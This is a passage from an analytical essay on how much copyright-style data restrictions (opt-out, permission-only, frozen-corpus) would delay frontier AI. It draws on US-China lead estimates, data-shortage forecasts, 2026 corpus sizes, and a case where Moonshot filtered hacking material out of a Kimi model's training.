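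ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. The formula for converting compute into time gives a similar lead of about 14 months at a *G* of 10. The institute estimates that distillation from American models lets Chinese developers make up about half of the lead.

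A Chinese rival can therefore reach an ability about 6.5 months after the leader by following it, or about 13 months after the leader's original date by working alone. If a restriction delays the leader by nine months, the rival would arrive 15.5 months after the original date by following, so it does better working alone and arrives after 13. The frontier slips by the full nine months, and the leader stays ahead by four months instead of 6.5. Under the simple rule of thumb, the frontier would have slipped by 6.5 months and the rival would have taken the lead.

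The truth probably lies between these two answers. A rival that has just copied the leader's best model is still ahead of where it would have been alone, and it can keep learning from models and research that are already public.

Ideas spread even without access to a model's output. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that they worked. A restriction that delays the leader's next discovery also delays the imitations.

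American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but a slowdown by the American leader will also affect them less. The frontier would then be delayed by at most about 13 months.

A rival could also speed up when the leader slows, if customers, investors or researchers move to it. The delay at the frontier would then be shorter than the current gap between the two. ChinaTalk doubts that revenue lost by American companies would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

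### What different countries allow

| Place | Training on protected works without permission | Closest example rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Judges have accepted some of it as fair use, but the law is unsettled | None yet |
| European Union | Allowed with lawful access unless the owner opts out | Opt-out |
| United Kingdom | Commercial training in Britain needs a licence, but the position of models trained abroad is unclear | Permission-only, within its borders |
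| Japan and Singapore | Broadly allowed | None |
| China | Developers of public services must respect copyright, but many other uses are exempt | None in practice |

*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025), an essay on the legal site Lawfare, explains that China's 2023 guidelines do not cover models that are unavailable to the Chinese public, or models that support research or industry. Even services offered to the public seem to face little copyright enforcement. In a paper on one of its models, DeepSeek named Anna's Archive, a library of pirated books, as a source of training text.

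It is much less clear whether these differences have led any developer to train elsewhere. Oliver Howley, a partner at the law firm Proskauer, says clients already consider copyright rules when they decide where to train and invest. He gives no names or numbers, and his clients include developers who found licensing unworkable. Biga (2026) warns in *The Battle for Data* that strict rules could make companies relocate. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, published the brief, and Meta paid for the research. Hwang and Levine list Japan, Singapore and Israel as safe havens but do not name a company that has moved to one.

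Britain is a poor test because few of the largest training runs would have taken place there anyway. Hwang and Levine report that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputers.

Moving would also help a developer less if a rule covered sales, as the three example rules do. A developer that trained in Singapore would still have to obey them or give up its American and European customers. Open-weight models are harder to control, because customers can download them from a company that does no business in their country.

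Biga estimates that the EU's opt-out system preserves €942 billion of extra output by 2035 compared with a duty to license everything, assuming that such a duty would substantially slow AI development. Even if the figure is right, it measures Europe's loss. Europe could lose that much without delaying the global frontier of AI at all, if the leading developers carried on elsewhere.

### The argument that limits at home help China

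Hwang and Levine argue that American developers face more than 40 lawsuits, with damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company infringed intentionally. Like Anthropic's lawyers, they think no developer could license everything. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities are opening public data and building exchanges where companies can trade it. Hwang and Levine conclude that Congress or the courts should declare training on publicly available data legal. OpenAI made a similar argument to the US government in 2025.

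The argument has support in Washington. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI to preserve the US lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his former AI adviser David Sacks as putting that lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts".

A data rule would end American developers' lead only if it delayed them by more than the length of that lead. That is hard to reconcile with the substitution reply, because a rule barely reduces the lead of developers who can replace nearly all the lost data. If the rule would end their lead, the data must be hard to replace, and campaigners for delay are right about the fourth premise. A critic can hold that some rules are harmless and others ruinous, but needs to say which kind they mean.

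Hwang and Levine's strongest point is that damages for past copying could bankrupt a company regardless of what text it trains on next. This threat is separate from a rule about future training. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that even a very large payment need not stop a developer.

China's supposed advantage in data also looks small. Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that large platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers, so Chinese and American developers pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, web pages. An American rule requiring permission to train on those pages would leave them available to Chinese developers, but a site that put its articles behind a login would keep out developers from both countries.

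Compute gives the United States a much larger margin. If developers in both countries were equally efficient, a 16-fold advantage in compute would let American developers absorb an *m* of up to 16 before a Chinese rival caught up. The permission-only rule would reduce that advantage to about ninefold at its middle estimate of 1.8, and to less than twofold at the top of its range, 9. Long rules are the most likely to change the leader. The frozen-corpus rule would use up the whole advantage in about two and a half years if *m* tripled each year, or in nearly seven years if *m* grew by a factor of 1.51 each year.

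Many of the people making these arguments have something to gain. OpenAI is a defendant in copyright suits, and Meta paid for Biga's work and has also been sued. Hwang is general counsel of the newsletter platform Substack, and Levine is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute is what holds China back, and that tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such controls would weaken its competitors. But Anthropic is not the only source for this point, since Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee also names export controls and a lack of capital as the main constraints on Chinese start-ups.

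#### Could rivals agree on limits?

An international agreement would bind rival developers that the rule does not reach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps and warns that compliance will be hard to check. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he welcomes a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents but would keep the export controls.

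Such an agreement would be hard to verify for data. Large training runs need buildings full of chips, which inspectors can find and count, but six trillion tokens of text take up roughly 25 terabytes and fit on a few hard drives.

### The example rules in one country and in several

If Britain alone adopted any of the three rules, it would probably not delay the frontier. Developers could keep selling their old models there, withhold new ones, or train a separate British version. The European Union is a larger market, so developers might prefer to train one model that meets its rules and sell it everywhere. In that case, a European rule would affect the frontier even though the leading developers are American.

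A US rule would bind all the current leaders. The table applies the rule of thumb to the delays at a *G* of 10, assuming the nearest unbound rival is three, seven or 13 months behind.

| Rule | Leader's own delay | Frontier delay, 3-month gap | Frontier delay, 7-month gap | Frontier delay, 13-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 5 days (0 to 4 weeks) | 5 days (0 to 4 weeks) | 5 days (0 to 4 weeks) | 5 days (0 to 4 weeks) |
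| Permission-only | 3 months (2 weeks to 11 months) | 3 months (2 weeks to 3 months) | 3 months (2 weeks to 7 months) | 3 months (2 weeks to 11 months) |
| Permission-only, with a clause on generators | 5 months (4 weeks to 15 months) | 3 months (4 weeks to 3 months) | 5 months (4 weeks to 7 months) | 5 months (4 weeks to 13 months) |
| Frozen-corpus, over two years of progress | 5 to 22 months | 3 months | 5 to 7 months | 5 to 13 months |

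Rivals not bound by the rules do not change the result for the opt-out rule and barely change the middle estimate for the permission-only rule. They matter most for the severe rules, whose largest delays would mainly change who leads. Raschka's three-month gap comes from a period of fast progress, so it should be compared with the shorter delays calculated for that pace. The permission-only rule would then delay the leader by about 1.5 months, well under the three-month gap.

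These figures hardly change if the European Union and the United Kingdom join the United States, because the next most advanced developers are Chinese. Wider adoption mainly makes it harder for developers to avoid the rule by moving. If China joined and enforced the rule, the nearest unbound developer would probably be much further behind, and the frontier would be delayed by as much as the leader is, which the second column shows. For the opt-out rule, that delay is still about five days.

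## Check the estimate against forecasts of a data shortage

A natural shortage of human text would affect American and Chinese developers alike, much as a data restriction would if every country enforced it. Epoch AI has forecast such a shortage since 2022, and the first date it predicted has passed. The years since then provide a rough test of the substitution reply on full-sized models, which the small matched experiments could not.

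### The first forecast

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated when a single training run would use the whole stock of available text. They projected the size of the largest training corpora, which was growing fast, and the stock of text, which was growing slowly. For high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better web pages, the median dates fell in 2024, and they forecast that developers would reach the limit before 2026. For low-quality text, the range was 2030 to 2050.

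Villalobos and colleagues did not forecast that AI progress would stop on those dates, and they called their own assumptions unrealistic because they assumed that trends would continue and that nobody would find a much better way to use data. In a poll, Epoch AI staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. Staff also shared an intuition that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than compute, since generated text and greater efficiency would make up for a shortage. In 2023 Amodei put the chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data at 10%.

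The forecast was right about demand but underestimated supply. The forecast stock of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024. Developers found that much more of the web was usable than they had thought.

Its 90% intervals were little more than two years wide. They allowed for uncertainty about growth rates but not for being wrong about which text was good enough. The delay ranges for the three example rules have a similar weakness, since they cover uncertainty in *m* but not the possibility of being wrong about which data matter.

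### Why the date moved to 2028

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised the estimate of the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that models would fully use that stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

To estimate the stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. They estimated an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could keep 10% to 40% of this after filtering, and that training on the same text several times would multiply its value by three to five. The low ends give 510 trillion × 0.1 × 3, or about 150 trillion tokens, and the high ends give 510 trillion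 × 0.4 × 5, or about 1,000 trillion.

On the demand side, the largest known corpora held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and corpora had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continues, a stock of *S* trillion tokens lasts

years = ln (*S*/10) / ln 2.4

| Usable stock | Years from 2024 until one run uses it all |
|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.6 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3.9 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 5.3 |

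The published range extends to 2032 partly because Villalobos and colleagues allowed for slower growth in compute, which would reduce demand for text.

The formula also roughly accounts for the shift in the forecast date from 2024 to 2028. The estimate rose from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, a thirtyfold increase, which is equivalent to 3.9 years under the formula. Most of the increase came from two findings. Carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two to five times.

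Because the relationship is logarithmic, even large changes in the stock move the date only modestly. If the opt-out rule removed 8% of usable text, the shortage would come about five weeks sooner. If it removed 90%, the shortage would come 2.6 years sooner. Any resulting delay to AI progress would depend on what developers do once the text runs short.

The date depends on how developers train their models. Many deliberately "overtrain", training a small model on more text than is best for its ability, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock of text by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. Developers short of text could instead train larger models on the same corpus. In the paper's simple model of this approach, the gain was equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

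### What forecasters expected developers to do

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get around the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from each token. They reasoned that AI companies, which spent far more on compute than on data, would shift money towards data if it became the tighter limit. Private messages and posts on closed platforms might add one or two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues thought using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy.

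Images and video looked more promising in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is equivalent to roughly 400 trillion tokens of text. It is uncertain whether a model learns as much from them as from text. The article called data the most uncertain of the four limits it studied, and power and chips the most binding.

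By 2025 Epoch AI was less worried about a shortage. Its *AI in 2030* argued that data would not run out by 2030, "although human-generated text might". It gave the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose reinforcement learning started from an estimated tens of millions of human-written tokens and produced trillions more.

Others were more worried. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on both of the institute's forecasts, told the Associated Press that there was "a serious bottleneck here" (O'Brien, 2024, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*). In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion synthetic tokens and feed them back in. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining in its familiar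 form would end. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that leading researchers have publicly said the supply of high-quality human text is exhausted.

Some researchers still take this view. Yu and Xiong, whose experiments on rewriting a small corpus bear on the permission-only rule, hold that data has replaced compute as the main limit. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) predicts that the shortage will end the familiar method of scaling, but not AI progress.

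### What happened by December 2026

Pretraining corpora kept growing, but much more slowly than the trend. The Llama figures below come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The others come from the developers' reports: *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens | Share of a 300-trillion-token stock |
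|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 5% |
| Solar Open | 2026 | 19.7 trillion | 7% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |

If corpora had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 90 trillion by 2026. The largest in the table has 33 trillion. The leading American companies no longer publish their corpus sizes, so theirs may be larger.

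Some of these tokens are synthetic, so the developers used less of the stock of human-written text than the table suggests. Solar Open's corpus includes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens. For Trinity Large, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion, including about 6.5 trillion rewritten from web pages with methods based on *BeyondWeb*.

Developers also changed where they looked for gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed in early 2025. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 did not. Reinforcement learning became a main source of gains. Mynet's *İnternetteki veri azalınca gözler şirket içi yazışmalara çevrildi*, relaying a report by The Information, describes rising demand from AI companies for other businesses' internal messages, emails and code histories.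 The data broker Protege said its gross volume had risen from about $30 million to at least $100 million in a year. One start-up, Warmly, turned down four offers for its records, the highest for about $300,000.

Ability did not slow. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks in 2026 was about twice as fast as before.

Pretraining on more text also still improves models. The DeepSeek report compares V4-Flash and V4-Pro with the company's previous model, V3.2, before any post-training. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, V3.2 scored 28.3, V4-Flash 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, the two new models were only 2.3 points apart.

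V4-Pro trained on almost the same number of tokens as V4-Flash but could recall far more obscure facts, presumably because it had more room to store them. This supports the worry that tests on small models understate how much a poor corpus would harm a large one. But the harm would mainly be to factual recall, and the two models' scores on school maths problems differed by less than two points.

Text is already scarce in some languages. Stan (2026) reports a shortage of Chinese text and a plan by Beijing to build national datasets by 2028 in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. Solar Open's developers had about 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean text and 13 trillion of English, and they raised the synthetic share of training data to 64% in later phases. They could still use all of that English text, which a developer under the permission-only rule could not do.

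The stock of human text may also be growing more slowly than the web. The AI Index cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has written more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025. DeepSeek filters out automatically generated pages to avoid model collapse. Under the frozen-corpus rule, developers would therefore lose less new human writing than the web's growth suggests.

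### How well the test fits a legal restriction

The largest documented corpora roughly doubled in two years instead of growing almost sixfold, yet progress sped up. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument for delay, which assumes that slower growth in data means slower growth in ability.

But the data shortage that would have tested substitution has not happened. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about a ninth of the estimated stock, or a third of the lowest estimate. Villalobos and colleagues give the amount of text that suits a training run of *C* calculations as the square root of (20/6) × *C* tokens. For 10²⁶ calculations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, that is about 18 trillion tokens, which developers could easily find. They were limited by compute, or by their choice to spend it on reinforcement learning instead.

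GPT-4.5 is consistent with two explanations of why developers chose reinforcement learning. A sceptic could say that good text was running short, but a simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning improved models more for the same money. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit.

Developers avoided the shortage forecast in 2022 largely by using more web text, which the permission-only rule would forbid. That rule would also forbid most images and video, which are copyrighted too. The forecast's failure is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the permission-only rule, but better evidence about the opt-out rule, which would leave most of the web available for training.

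Developers had four years' warning of a natural shortage and used them to build the systems that now produce trillions of synthetic tokens. A sudden ban would give them no time to prepare. They would have to audit their sources, rebuild the corpus and repeat many small experiments before starting another large run, and the compute multiplier doesn't include this work. If it took three months and nothing else could go on meanwhile, the first model under the permission-only rule would arrive about six months late instead of three. Later models would not have the extra delay, and announcing the rule a year ahead might avoid it. Developers would also be much better prepared for a ban in 2027 than they would have been for one in 2022.

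None of these forecasts estimates how many months copyright limits would add to AI timelines. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* comes closest, with a passage on what would happen if courts ruled against unlicensed training. It considers a large cut in the volume of text unlikely, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and large publishers would sell licences. It says the quality of the text could fall, though, since the limits would most affect books and reputable news.

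That judgement assumes that owners have to enforce their rights in court. Under the permission-only rule, the developer must show an auditor a licence for each source, even if the author could not sue. The passage fits the American position at the end of 2026 much better, and there it agrees with the estimate of a small delay under the opt-out rule. For the permission-only rule, the record gives no reason to lower the middle estimate of three months or to rule out the upper end of 11 months.

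## Judge whether the time gained is worth having

At the middle estimates, the opt-out rule delays the frontier of AI by about five days and the permission-only rule by about three months. The value of that time depends on when the delay happens, whether anyone uses it to make AI safer, and what else the rule changes.

### The case for small delays

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, says people tend to dismiss limited obstacles, concluding that stalling AI gains nothing if nobody can stall it forever. She thinks even a year or two would be valuable, for four reasons. Safety research and policy work make some progress every year. Relations between countries change, so rivals who can't agree now may agree later. Public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading, and people who change their minds may support a longer delay. And if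 disaster is otherwise likely, a few years of unforeseen events can only improve the odds.

These reasons also apply to a delay of months or days, but they weaken as it gets shorter. If 2,000 people worked on AI safety, three months would give them 500 person-years and five days would give them 27. A campaign that occupied 20 people for two years would take 40 person-years away from safety research, more than the 27 gained from the opt-out rule, if those people would otherwise have done such research, though most copyright lawyers and illustrators would not have. The political reasons require longer delays, because few treaty negotiations or changes of government are completed within three months.

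A data rule also gives developers no reason to spend the time gained on safety. A developer that lost much of its corpus would assign people to licences, filters and synthetic text, and might take some of them from its safety team. The treaty that PauseAI proposes would give developers a reason, because the pause would last until they knew how to build the systems safely.

The opt-out rule is badly aimed and barely slows AI developers, because a developer that loses a web page can usually find the same facts on another one. Grace expects even badly aimed regulation to slow AI, since obstructing something is much easier than making it work. Her example of how far caution can slow a valuable technology is the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But vaccine makers had no substitute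 for human trials.

Her point holds better for compliance work, which could delay the first model under the permission-only rule as much as the missing text does.

### When the extra time falls

Grace also lists arguments against slowing AI now, though she thinks they could go either way. One is that safety research may work better on more advanced systems, so people who can slow AI only a little should save the effort for later.

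Most data rules would do badly by this standard, because a one-time loss delays every stage of AI progress equally. Suppose that, without a rule, AI would be able to do most safety research by June 2028 and would become hard to control in June 2029. The permission-only rule would delay both dates by three months, leaving a year between them. The extra three months would come before that year, when the systems are weaker and there is less to learn from them.

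The second date might hardly move if AI becomes hard to control mainly because it gets good at writing software, since the permission-only rule barely delays AI's progress at programming.

The frozen-corpus rule does lengthen the time between the two dates, because its delay grows every year. The gap increases from one year to about 14 and a half months at the low estimate of the yearly loss, and to nearly two years at the high estimate. But it is also the hardest rule to enforce and the most likely to give the lead to a developer it doesn't cover.

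Grace thinks losing the lead isn't always worse for safety. She built simple models of two developers who divide their effort between safety and speed. In one, the rival spends nothing on safety, and the first developer would give up any chance of winning if it spent everything on safety. Half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and an uncontrolled system has a 7% chance of causing doom. The first developer still does best by spending everything on safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning. This result would apply to a data rule only if the restricted developer put its effort into safety work that its rivals can use. The rule doesn't require the developer to do safety work or to make that work usable by rivals.

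Waiting to restrict data has a drawback too, because the same loss of data causes half the delay once progress is twice as fast. But if AI also made safety researchers twice as productive, they would get as much done in the shorter time.

### Allying with other opponents of AI

Artists, publishers and privacy campaigners already want data restrictions, so people who fear advanced AI could join them. In December 2022, the month of Grace's essay, a writer who sympathised with much of it argued against such an alliance. The writer saw no harm in these people telling artists that they too wanted delay, for other reasons, but thought that backing the laws artists wanted would do a good deal of harm.

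The main objection was that blocking one of AI's several inputs changes what kind of AI developers build, as well as how fast they build it. Artists don't choose their demands to prevent extinction, so a law that met those demands would make AI safer only by coincidence. The law could also be hard to replace with a better one, and might deny researchers data that would help them align AI with human aims. The writer imagined that a system trained only on public-domain works might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago.

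The permission-only rule would be less harmful than that, because it would still allow recent research papers, open-source code and Wikipedia. But it would remove most blogs and hobby pages. If such writing helps a model understand what people want, the rule could make alignment harder, though nobody has tested this. An exemption for safety researchers would help only a little, because many of them study models that commercial developers have trained.

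The writer also mentioned overhang, a burst of progress when a restriction ends. For the permission-only rule, the burst would be modest, roughly three months of progress, or about 11 at the top of the range.

Replies to the essay were less pessimistic about allying with artists. A commenter who had organised climate protests suggested offering them a well-designed policy and working with whoever accepted it. The commenter argued that opposition to AI would grow anyway, and would produce bad laws if safety advocates stayed away. The essay's author conceded that if very powerful AI was less than five years off, meaning before December 2027, there might be little choice but to help vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules.

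An alliance also raises a question of honesty. In the 2022 discussion of licensing, one commenter wrote that anyone who wants to ban these models should campaign for a ban openly, and that banning them indirectly was evil. Existential Risk Observatory's proposal avoids this charge by stating that it aims both to protect authors and to slow AI.

Creators and safety campaigners can come into conflict even when everyone is candid. Creators mostly want licences, and in the estimate for the permission-only rule, licensed and private data remove about a third of the delay. A safety campaigner who wanted the longer delay would then have to oppose the deals that creators fought for.

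Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, feared that pressing for regulation would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Grace replied that plenty of people outside that community have a stake in AI and could act for themselves. Creators have done so by filing dozens of lawsuits. Many of them would have sued without outside funding, so a safety-minded funder who supports one of these suits can take credit only for the difference the money makes.

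### Whether less text makes AI harder to control

In the 2022 discussion of licensing, a commenter raised the most specific worry about side effects, that scarce text would push developers towards reinforcement learning agents. A text predictor gets its habits largely from human writing, while reinforcement learning can also strengthen tricks that a task's designers did not intend.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) explains the difference by what a model can learn. As models trained on human text grow, they get closer to predicting that text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the target, so models can learn skills that people don't have.

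Developers have since made this move without any law restricting their text, but their reasons are disputed. Legal scholar Nicholas Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) linked the rise of reasoning models to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Some leading researchers blamed a limited supply of good text. If they were right, a legal restriction would add to a shortage that had already changed how developers train their models.

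But text was not yet scarce, and the more recent evidence favours another reason: reinforcement learning gave better returns. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as its earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training. Moonshot applied reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects and rebuilt its training systems so that each addition of compute brought "stable, predictable returns". On the company's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

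If developers shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning because it gave better returns, a data rule would add little to that shift. The opt-out rule would hardly change the choice between the two. The permission-only rule would make pretraining less effective at teaching everyday knowledge, but reinforcement learning is a poor substitute there. The frozen-corpus rule would push developers toward reinforcement learning the most, since practice on existing tasks is one of the few uses of compute that could still improve a model without new data.

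None of the three rules would make developers give up pretraining, so their agents would still start from human text. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter preferred an agent built on a language model to a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered games without being told the rules. Comma shows that developers can still build a useful text model under the strictest licensing rule, so they seem unlikely to switch to systems like MuZero.

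### Data and compute as levers

Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes reducing the supply of compute but not restricting data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why regulators might prefer compute. It is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and only a few companies supply it. They rate the other inputs to AI on the same four properties. The last column of the table adds the circumstances in which data do best.

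| Property | Compute | Data | Best case for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Crawlers leave records on the sites they visit |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Owners can withhold unpublished records |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | An auditor with access can count tokens |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | A few archives hold some specialist data |

Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres of the largest class in 2023. But a training corpus fits on a few hard drives, so an inspector has to see a developer's files to know what it trained on.

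A chip's owner can stop others from using it, and only one developer can use it at a time. But a published text costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of developers can train on it at once. Sastry and colleagues compare this problem with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. They also worry that rules on information mostly restrain people who obey the law, while foreign developers and lawbreakers carry on.

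Tokens are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to their value, since a little specialist text can help a model more in one subject than a large amount of general text. Data differs from chips most clearly in supply. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces, while web text comes from millions of sites.

The compute multiplier allows a direct comparison between restricting data and restricting compute. Losing 44% of its training compute sets a developer back as much as an *m* of 1.8, or about three months at a *G* of 10. A regulator who wanted a three-month delay could aim for that cut. The permission-only rule could cause a delay of anywhere from two weeks to 11 months, and the regulator would not know how long until developers had tried every substitute.

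A compute limit also weakens the substitutes for restricted data. Developers need chips to generate synthetic text, have models practise tasks and test new algorithms, and a data rule leaves them free to buy more chips.

But developers find ways around compute limits too. American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the shortage forced the company to concentrate on "fundamental research and efficiency". Moonshot's newest model is only about three months behind the best closed models on one index. Some of that progress probably came from learning from American models' answers, which chip limits do not prevent.

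Sastry and colleagues say compute policy could be used to change the overall pace of AI, though they disagree among themselves about which uses of it are desirable. They warn that such policies can expose private and commercial information, can concentrate power, and gradually become less effective as algorithms improve.

### What governance scholars conclude

Caputo considers whether regulators could target data instead of compute. Although he was writing when many people feared a shortage of text, he concludes that data are unlikely to be the main obstacle to frontier progress, especially if synthetic data keep improving. The steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 weakens his premise about a shortage but strengthens his conclusion.

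He also warns against building law on one way of training AI. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, but such a threshold misses gains that come from other sources. Likewise, a data rule that counts pretraining tokens will miss the gains a model makes by practising tasks.

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to recommending data as a target, because they expect compute limits to fail in the long run. They compare the best model of each year with a "meek" one, trained on the same kind of text with a constant budget of $1,000. Using a scaling law, they express each model's loss as

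*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where *C* is effective compute. They assume that the leader spends about 3.6 times as much every year, while better chips and algorithms help both models equally. Its advantage grows at first. Then the curve flattens, and even huge spending buys only small reductions in loss, so the poorer developer catches up. By their formula, the gap is widest a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a leading model. They conclude that restricting total compute may not keep frontier abilities from spreading to everyone, and that regulators might have to turn to data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

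This supports data rules less than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues ask how long a powerful ability stays in a few hands, whereas a campaigner for delay wants to know when the first developer will reach it. They also assume that poor and rich developers have the same text. A licensing duty would take that text from poor developers first, so it might slow the spread of an ability while barely delaying its arrival. They are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which have driven much of the recent progress, and they have little data on how the gap has changed.

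In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) make a more general case for rules centred on data. They object to laws that pick out dangerous models by size or training compute, because a small model with the right data can beat a larger one. On a test of outlining objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and one with 3 billion scored 73.4. They suggest that a model needs a certain size to become fluent in a kind of task, after which the content of the data improves its accuracy more than further growth does.

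If that is right, regulators should consider what a corpus contains as well as how big it is. Gupta and colleagues point out that existing laws cover classified material, personal information and images of child sexual abuse, and that keeping such data out of training prevents harm before a developer uses any compute. None of this is a reason to slow AI in general. If a small amount of well-chosen data can replace a great deal of scale, a broad cut in web text may delay progress even less than its size suggests, while cutting a particular kind of data may delay it a great deal.

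### Restricting the data behind one dangerous ability

Restricting only the data that teach one dangerous skill would barely slow AI as a whole, but it may delay that skill for much longer than a broad rule would. When Rathi and Radford removed medical documents as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the effect on medical text matched that of a 30-fold cut in compute, which takes about 18 months to make up at a *G* of 10. Removing individual medical tokens would cause a delay of nearly four years. Their models were small, and the four-year figure is a long extrapolation, but even 18 months is six times the middle estimate for the permission-only rule.

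#### Hacking skills in a Chinese model

Moonshot tried a narrow restriction on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and did not want it to extend the frontier of hacking ability. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the released model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%.

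The filter worked, but the model still scored far above its predecessor, whose score was 33% according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, to 48.

Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, about 14 weeks before K3.1 Pro. If every point were equally hard to gain, the filter set progress back about 16 days. Points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain, so the odds of success (successes per failure) may be a fairer measure. The filter cut the odds from about 9.5 to 4.3, a setback of about four weeks at the same pace.

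General programming skill probably explains most of the shortfall, since someone who understands software well can often work out how it fails. The timing of the filter may explain some of the rest. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro was built from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

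#### Biological data

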